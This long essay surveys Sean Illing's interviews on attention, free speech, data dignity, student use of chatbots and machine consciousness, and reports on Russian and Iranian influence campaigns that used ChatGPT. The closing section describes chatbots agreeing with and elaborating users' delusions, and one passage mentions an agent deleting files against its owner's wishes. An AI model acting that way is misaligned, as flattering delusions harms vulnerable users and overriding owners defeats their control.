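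The essay's main evidence is that opinion on Trump and Ukraine barely moved during the impeachment, but this is weak support because party loyalty alone would produce the same steady polls, as Illing partly admits. He also gives two accounts of what causes the nihilism. Early in the essay he attributes it to a deliberate strategy. Later he writes that "we don't need a master puppeteer", since the race for content and clicks is enough. The second account is more worrying for AI, because AI makes content much cheaper to produce whether or not anyone is running a campaign. AI can also make checking cheaper, but only readers who trust the checkers will benefit.

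### Attention, monopoly and the limits of free speech

In early 2025, Illing interviewed the cable news host Chris Hayes about the race for clicks. In the edited transcript, *The real stakes of the war for your attention* (2025), Illing wrote that today's level of distraction "is not an accident", because an industry, known as the attention economy, captures people's attention and sells it to the highest bidder.

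Hayes told Illing that attention can be voluntary or involuntary. A person can choose to focus on a conversation, but if someone burst through the studio door, Hayes said, he would look before deciding to. A company that sells attention can exploit this reflex with alerts, movement and outrage, without persuading anyone that its material is worth their time.

In his book *The Sirens' Call*, Hayes compares this change to the Industrial Revolution. Industrial capitalism turned work into labour that people could sell by the hour, and technology companies have turned attention into something they can sell. Washingtonian (2025) calls the argument "bombastic". The comparison also does not hold for pay, since workers receive a wage and can strike, while users get a free service and have no contract to renegotiate. It is still useful for thinking about democracy. An advertiser pays for a minute of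 attention regardless of what attracted it, so an invented scandal can earn as much as a careful investigation and costs far less to produce.

The novelist and digital rights activist Cory Doctorow, Illing's guest in October 2025, explains why people stay on services that treat them badly. He calls the way platforms decline "enshittification", which is also the title of his 2025 book. A platform first treats its users well to gather them in one place. It then favours advertisers and publishers at the users' expense, and once those businesses also depend on it, it takes most of the value for itself. Facebook first showed people their friends' posts, then filled their feeds with advertisements and publishers' articles, and later made publishers pay to reach their own followers. Users stay because their friends are there, and no one person can move the whole group. Doctorow blames weak competition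 law and legal barriers to rival services that would let people leave without losing touch with their friends.

Doctorow's diagnosis and Illing's 2020 essay, which blames the new competition for clicks, can both be right despite their apparent conflict, because publishers compete fiercely for attention on platforms that have few serious rivals. The two problems need different remedies. Breaking up a platform or forcing it to connect with others would give users alternatives without requiring officials to decide what anyone may say. But the successors might still depend on advertising and reward the same outrage, as competing cable channels do. Jaron Lanier also objects to the advertising model.

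The month before, Illing had talked to Fara Dabhoiwala, a Princeton University historian who wrote *What Is Free Speech?* (2025). Dabhoiwala traces the modern ideal of free speech to *Cato's Letters*, essays that two London journalists published in the 1720s. The journalists defended speech as an individual right against the state. In his view, they said little about who has the power to be heard, or about people who lie for money. American law kept much of this approach. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 also protected free expression, but made citizens answerable for abuses that the law defined.

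On a social media platform, the company has most of the power over speech. The US First Amendment restricts the government, not companies, so a platform can remove a post, bury it or show it to millions. A 1996 law also protects the platform from most liability for what its users write. Someone can therefore be free to speak and still have no audience, while a liar who is good at provoking people gets one at the company's expense.

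Dabhoiwala is more willing than Gershberg and Illing to let the law set limits, so their warning about how politicians use such rules applies to his position. Harari's plan to hold companies liable for what they promote partly avoids this problem, since a post could stay up without a company promoting it to millions. His plan would face trouble in the United States, where the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that a platform's choices about what to show can count as protected speech.

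### Russian and Iranian campaigns in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, allows a partial check on these fears. It describes two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators controlled a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they seem to have produced much of the organisation's published research. The operators used ChatGPT for forged leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. However, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and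 Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used the model to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names, published or republished by about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments came closest to an automated flood, but Antoniuk reports that they drew few likes, views or replies.

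The campaigns had some success. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, the first it had classed as high-impact. The five campaigns in its first such report, in May 2024, had scored no higher than 2. But the high-impact campaigns succeeded through editors and researchers whom the operators had deceived, much as Bannon needed the New York Times to carry his story about Clinton. OpenAI wrote that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

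In both campaigns, people used AI to carry out their own plans, so the campaigns fit the pattern of *The Paradox of Democracy* better than Harari's picture of machines joining the conversation. The ignored comments are also evidence against the simplest fear about AI propaganda, that whoever can generate the most text will dominate public debate, because comments nobody reads can't exhaust or confuse anyone. But OpenAI can see only what happens on its own services, and a propagandist can run an open-weight model privately. Its figures on likes and articles also don't show whether anyone changed their mind or gave up on finding the truth.

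## Interviews on what AI does to human thought and purpose

Jaron Lanier, Illing's guest on 31 March 2025 in a Gray Area series on AI, thinks everything that AI does should be described as something people do, using software for some of the work. That description fits the influence campaigns that OpenAI exposed, which people planned and ran with the help of software. Lanier is a computer scientist who developed early virtual reality headsets in the 1980s and has worked at Microsoft since 2006, according to UnHerd. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, though according to Lanier's website, he needs to keep his writing about technology separate from the company.

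Illing's introduction to *Will AI become God?* (2025), an edited transcript from The Gray Area, began with "It's hard to know what to think about AI." He could easily imagine chatbots making almost everything people do faster and smarter, and just as easily imagine them taking jobs and upending society. He described Lanier as a humanist who loves technology. Lanier argued that the usual way of talking about AI is both wrong and intentionally misleading, which Illing called "somewhat controversial."

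### Jaron Lanier on AI as collaboration

Illing asked what Lanier meant by saying that the field of AI rests on "an almost metaphysical assertion". Lanier replied that engineers assert they are creating intelligence, and he traced this assertion to the Turing test. In this thought experiment, a machine passes if a person exchanging messages with it can't tell it from a human. Lanier said that no other science, except perhaps the kind that supports stage magicians, is based on fooling people, and that fooling people achieves nothing in itself.

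Lanier made a different objection on the podcast The Creative Process in April 2025. When a judge can't tell the computer from the human, the computer may have become more like a human, or the human more like a computer. Lanier thinks social media have already made people more like computers, because people let algorithms guide them. This is the better objection. Developers now test whether a program runs or an answer is correct, which has little to do with fooling anyone, but none of those tests would detect a change in the users.

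Lanier instead describes AI as a new and sometimes very useful form of collaboration between people. A model produces its answers from patterns in the work of millions of people who have never met. According to Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026), he told an audience in April 2026 that people normally speak of AI as an object that does one thing or another. In an essay, USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he concedes that the two descriptions are equivalent in strictly technical terms, so no experiment could decide between them. His case depends on what each description leads people to do.

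Illing asked what harm there was in treating AI as a new entity. Lanier answered "potentially nothing", since people believe all kinds of things. But he thinks engineering differs from mathematics. A proof is true even if nobody reads it, while a technology makes sense only if it has a "designated beneficiary", a person it is for. Once engineers treat the technology as a new entity, they lose that standard for judging their work. Calling it a god makes this worse, because people expect to serve a god and don't ask whether it is useful.

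Lanier's description makes it easier to hold someone responsible. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, saying "the AI made a mistake" leaves nobody to question. Asking whose writing the advice came from, and who chose to train on it, leads to people and companies that a court can deal with. The description helps much less with Stuart Russell's worry, because an agent that deletes files against its owner's wishes is just as far out of control even if everything it learned came from people.

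The argument about beneficiaries assumes that only people can benefit, so it would fail if an AI system had experiences of its own. Even a technology with a clear beneficiary can also harm everyone else.

### Paying people for data

Lanier's answer to that second problem is to have more people benefit. The new business model for the internet that he and Illing discussed fits a proposal he calls data dignity, under which companies would pay the people whose work goes into their models. His reasoning, as TechCentral.ie reports it, is that data comes from people's work. Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, the page for a May 2026 podcast interview with Lanier, presents data dignity as an alternative to mass unemployment and government handouts. People would earn money by contributing to AI, partly through kinds of creative work that don't exist yet.

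Paying contributors requires working out who contributed what. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a recorded talk, covers Lanier's proposal for a "provenance calculation", which would estimate how much particular inputs influenced a model's result. The obvious method is to remove one person's work and measure how much worse the model gets, but this fails when many people have contributed the same thing. If a thousand web pages explain how to bake bread and the model needs only one of them to answer, removing any single page changes nothing, so nobody who wrote one would be paid.

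Game theory has a fairer rule, the Shapley value. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add when contributors arrive one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the bread example, the first page to arrive adds everything and the others add nothing. Each page is equally likely to be first, so each author gets a thousandth of the payment. An exact calculation for a real model would require retraining it on an impossible number of combinations, so any working system would have to use estimates, which contributors would dispute.

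The sums might also disappoint people. Suppose an AI company earns $50 billion a year and pays a fifth of it, $10 billion, to 500 million contributors. Split equally, that is $20 each. If half the money went to the most influential 1%, those 5 million people would get $1,000 each and everyone else about $10. Hardly anyone could live on such royalties, so Lanier's hope for new creative work matters more than payment for old data. Paying for each contribution would also reward people for producing them in bulk, which chatbots make easy. TechCentral.ie reports that Lanier is amused that chatbots now write fluent defences of data dignity, having read so much about it.

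### When AI does the work

Lanier's standard reply to people who ask whether AI will surpass them is that a car goes faster than any human runner, yet nobody says that the car has become a better runner. In *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane*, Landymore takes this reply from Lanier's 2023 interview with the Guardian.

This is true of sport, because spectators want to watch a person run. It would have been little comfort to a messenger whose customers only wanted their letters delivered. Most paid work is like the messenger's. A translator can refuse to compare herself with a machine, but her clients will still compare the two on price. The rule that technology must benefit someone doesn't help her much either, because it does benefit her clients.

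Data dignity would at least pay her for the translations that trained the model. How long the payments lasted would depend on how much developers continued to rely on human work. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Language models start with human writing, but developers also train them on math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The more a model learns this way, the weaker a contributor's claim to a share of its earnings.

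Some kinds of pride are easier to protect than income. Chess players still take pride in their skill decades after computers overtook them. But many people are proud of being needed, as a doctor is when a patient depends on her judgment. A royalty is evidence that her past work was useful, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep asking for her opinion.

In 2018, before he had a podcast, Illing did a written interview for Vox with the anthropologist David Graeber about jobs that even the people doing them consider pointless. The economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that technology would shorten the working week to about 15 hours, but Graeber argued that societies had created useless jobs instead. If he was right, much paid work had stopped giving people a purpose long before ChatGPT, and people who lost such jobs would lose their wages but not much pride.

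Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, has studied the same disappointment on a larger scale. He talked to Illing about progress and attention on 1 December 2025. His book *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022) covers the years from 1870 to 2010, when research laboratories, large corporations and global trade made much of the world far richer. DeLong argues that people baked a big enough pie but were much worse at slicing and tasting it, meaning sharing the wealth and using it to live well. AI could enlarge the pie again without helping people share it or live well. Free time is also worth less if the attention economy takes most of it.

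### James Walsh on students and AI

A college essay is an exception to the rule about the messenger, because nobody needs the finished product. The teacher already has thirty others on the same subject. The beneficiary, in Lanier's sense, is the student, who learns by writing the essay. A student who has a chatbot write it misses that learning, which was the essay's only purpose.

On 30 June 2025 Illing discussed this with James Walsh, a features writer at New York magazine, whose article "Everyone Is Cheating Their Way Through College" had come out that spring. Longreads (2025) quotes a student from the article who would rather get good grades than work out a thesis by herself. She was writing an essay on critical pedagogy, a theory of how education can teach people to question authority. With ChatGPT, she said, "You just don't really have to think that much." Walsh also wrote about Chungin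 "Roy" Lee, a Columbia University student who relied on AI for his coursework and then developed Interview Coder, a tool for getting through technical job interviews.

Illing once called himself a "failed professor", according to Bayou Brief, and he has taught the kind of course that relies mainly on essays. Vox's description of the episode *If AI can do your classwork, why go to college?* focuses less on dishonesty than on whether anyone can learn to think "when something else does the thinking". Illing also has a political reason to care, because *The Paradox of Democracy* recommends teaching citizens how persuasion works on them, and this fails if they get through the lessons without doing any of the reasoning.

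Walsh's article argues that AI is only partly to blame, because high fees and a winner-takes-all economy had already made college feel like a transaction. This explains why students took up chatbots so quickly. Students who come for a credential lose nothing by skipping the work, as long as the credential keeps its value. Employers will eventually notice if it no longer indicates what a graduate can do.

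"Everyone" is an exaggeration. Hendrick's *The Death of the University Degree* reports a survey by Kizilcec, Chirikov and Smirnov of more than 95,000 students at twenty American research universities. About 9% admitted using AI to cheat, rising to more than a quarter of those who used AI every day. The survey hid individual answers to protect the students. One group saw a list of harmless statements, another saw the same list plus one about cheating, and each student reported only how many were true. Averages of 2.00 and 2.09, for example, would mean that about 9% had cheated. Hendrick thinks the true rate is almost certainly higher.

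Cheating is also the wrong measure of what students learn, because a student can let a chatbot do the thinking without breaking any rules. Hendrick describes an experiment in which students who had used ChatGPT averaged 57.5% on a test, 0.68 standard deviations below the others. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student without ChatGPT did better than about three-quarters of those with it. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for time spent on the task, so it wasn't simply because the ChatGPT users had worked less. Hendrick adds that newer research by Rismanchian found the same pattern outside the laboratory, among millions of students over several years. This is fairly strong evidence for the worry in Illing's episode, though students might learn more from a chatbot that asks them questions than from one that writes their answers.

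### Meghan O'Gieblyn and Mark C. Taylor on the human

Lanier wants people to change how they talk about AI. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who wrote *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), has studied where that way of talking came from. She talked to Illing some time after the show became The Gray Area in October 2022. According to Vox Media, she and Illing discussed the metaphors people use for being human, what people want from chatbots as companions, and transhumanism, a movement to overcome human limits through technology.

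Engineers borrowed words for the mind, such as "memory" and "learning", to describe computers, and psychologists then began to describe the brain as a computer that stores and processes information. Each comparison makes the other seem less like a metaphor. O'Gieblyn has felt the appeal of such comparisons herself. She told Nautilus that she discovered the work of the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 25, when she was losing her Christian belief in eternal life. Kurzweil described the self as a pattern of mental activity that people could one day upload to a computer. This idea offered her "a secular form of transcendence".

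The promise works only if the comparison is literally true. If a self is only a pattern, a copy of the pattern is the same person. But a machine could make the copy while the original was still alive, and the original would have no reason to take death less seriously. O'Gieblyn also noticed that proponents kept avoiding the question of whether the uploaded mind would have first-person experience.

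Her subject is awkward for Lanier too, because "collaboration" is also a metaphor, and it describes the arrangement he would like to see better than the one that exists. Collaborators usually know they are working together and have agreed to it. An illustrator who finds that a company has trained a model on her drawings, and that she is now losing commissions to it, may not feel she has collaborated with anyone.

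Illing had put a version of O'Gieblyn's question to the historian Michael Bess in a written Vox interview in 2018. Bess studies drugs, implants and genetic changes that could improve human abilities, and the two discussed whether technology was changing what it means to be human. AI raises the question in a different form because a chatbot, unlike an implant, can make an ability that seemed distinctively human look common without changing the person.

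Mark C. Taylor, a philosopher of religion and Illing's guest on 28 July 2025, is less troubled by that loss. In *After the Human* (2025) he argues against the idea that humans are separate from nature and superior to it, and treats intelligence as something people share with animals, plants and machines. His view is quite different from AI successionism, because people can give up a claim to superiority without giving up their place. But he wants people to recognise more kinds of mind, which is nearly the opposite of Lanier's view that recognising one in a computer makes for bad technology.

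### Michael Pollan on consciousness

The question of whether a computer could have a mind in the full sense came up again on 16 March 2026, when Illing interviewed the journalist Michael Pollan about *A World Appears*, his book on consciousness. Pollan had given his view of AI the month before in a radio interview, Michigan Public's *Michael Pollan says AI may 'think' — but it will never be conscious* (2026). He distinguishes solving problems, which a machine can do, from having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. He emphasizes feelings, which he connects with having a body that can suffer and die. A chatbot has no such body, so on this view it can describe fear well but can't feel it.

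Other people who know the technology well are less sure. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Michael Pollan Says AI Isn’t Conscious* (2026) mentions Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google fired after he claimed its language model was sentient. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has since said he is fairly confident that AI shows signs of sentience, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he can't be sure that Claude isn't conscious. A chatbot's own statements do little to settle the matter, and Lanier's reminder about where the words come from helps explain why. The chatbot learned from text in which people constantly describe their feelings, so it would produce similar descriptions whether or not it had feelings.

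Pollan's "never" is harder to defend. Many philosophers think that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. They ask what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. The person would go on behaving as before, and it is hard to name the chip at which experience would stop. The example counts against ruling out every possible machine, though it doesn't show that a chatbot is conscious, because a chatbot isn't a copy of a brain. Pollan himself says that nobody knows how the brain produces experience. If so, nobody can be certain that only a living body could do it. Vox's description of his conversation with Illing, *What is consciousness, really?*, is more cautious and ends with the possibility that it is right to remain uncertain.

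The same description lists "AI psychosis" among the subjects they covered, an informal name for cases in which long exchanges with a chatbot encourage a person's delusions. If a user claims that the neighbours are sending coded messages, a chatbot trained to please may agree and add details, where a friend would sooner or later object. The harm depends only on whether the user treats the chatbot as someone whose agreement means something, not on whether it is conscious. Lanier was worried about this in 2023. Landymore reports that he dismissed the question of whether AI would take over the world as "ridiculous" and warned that people might instead die "through insanity".
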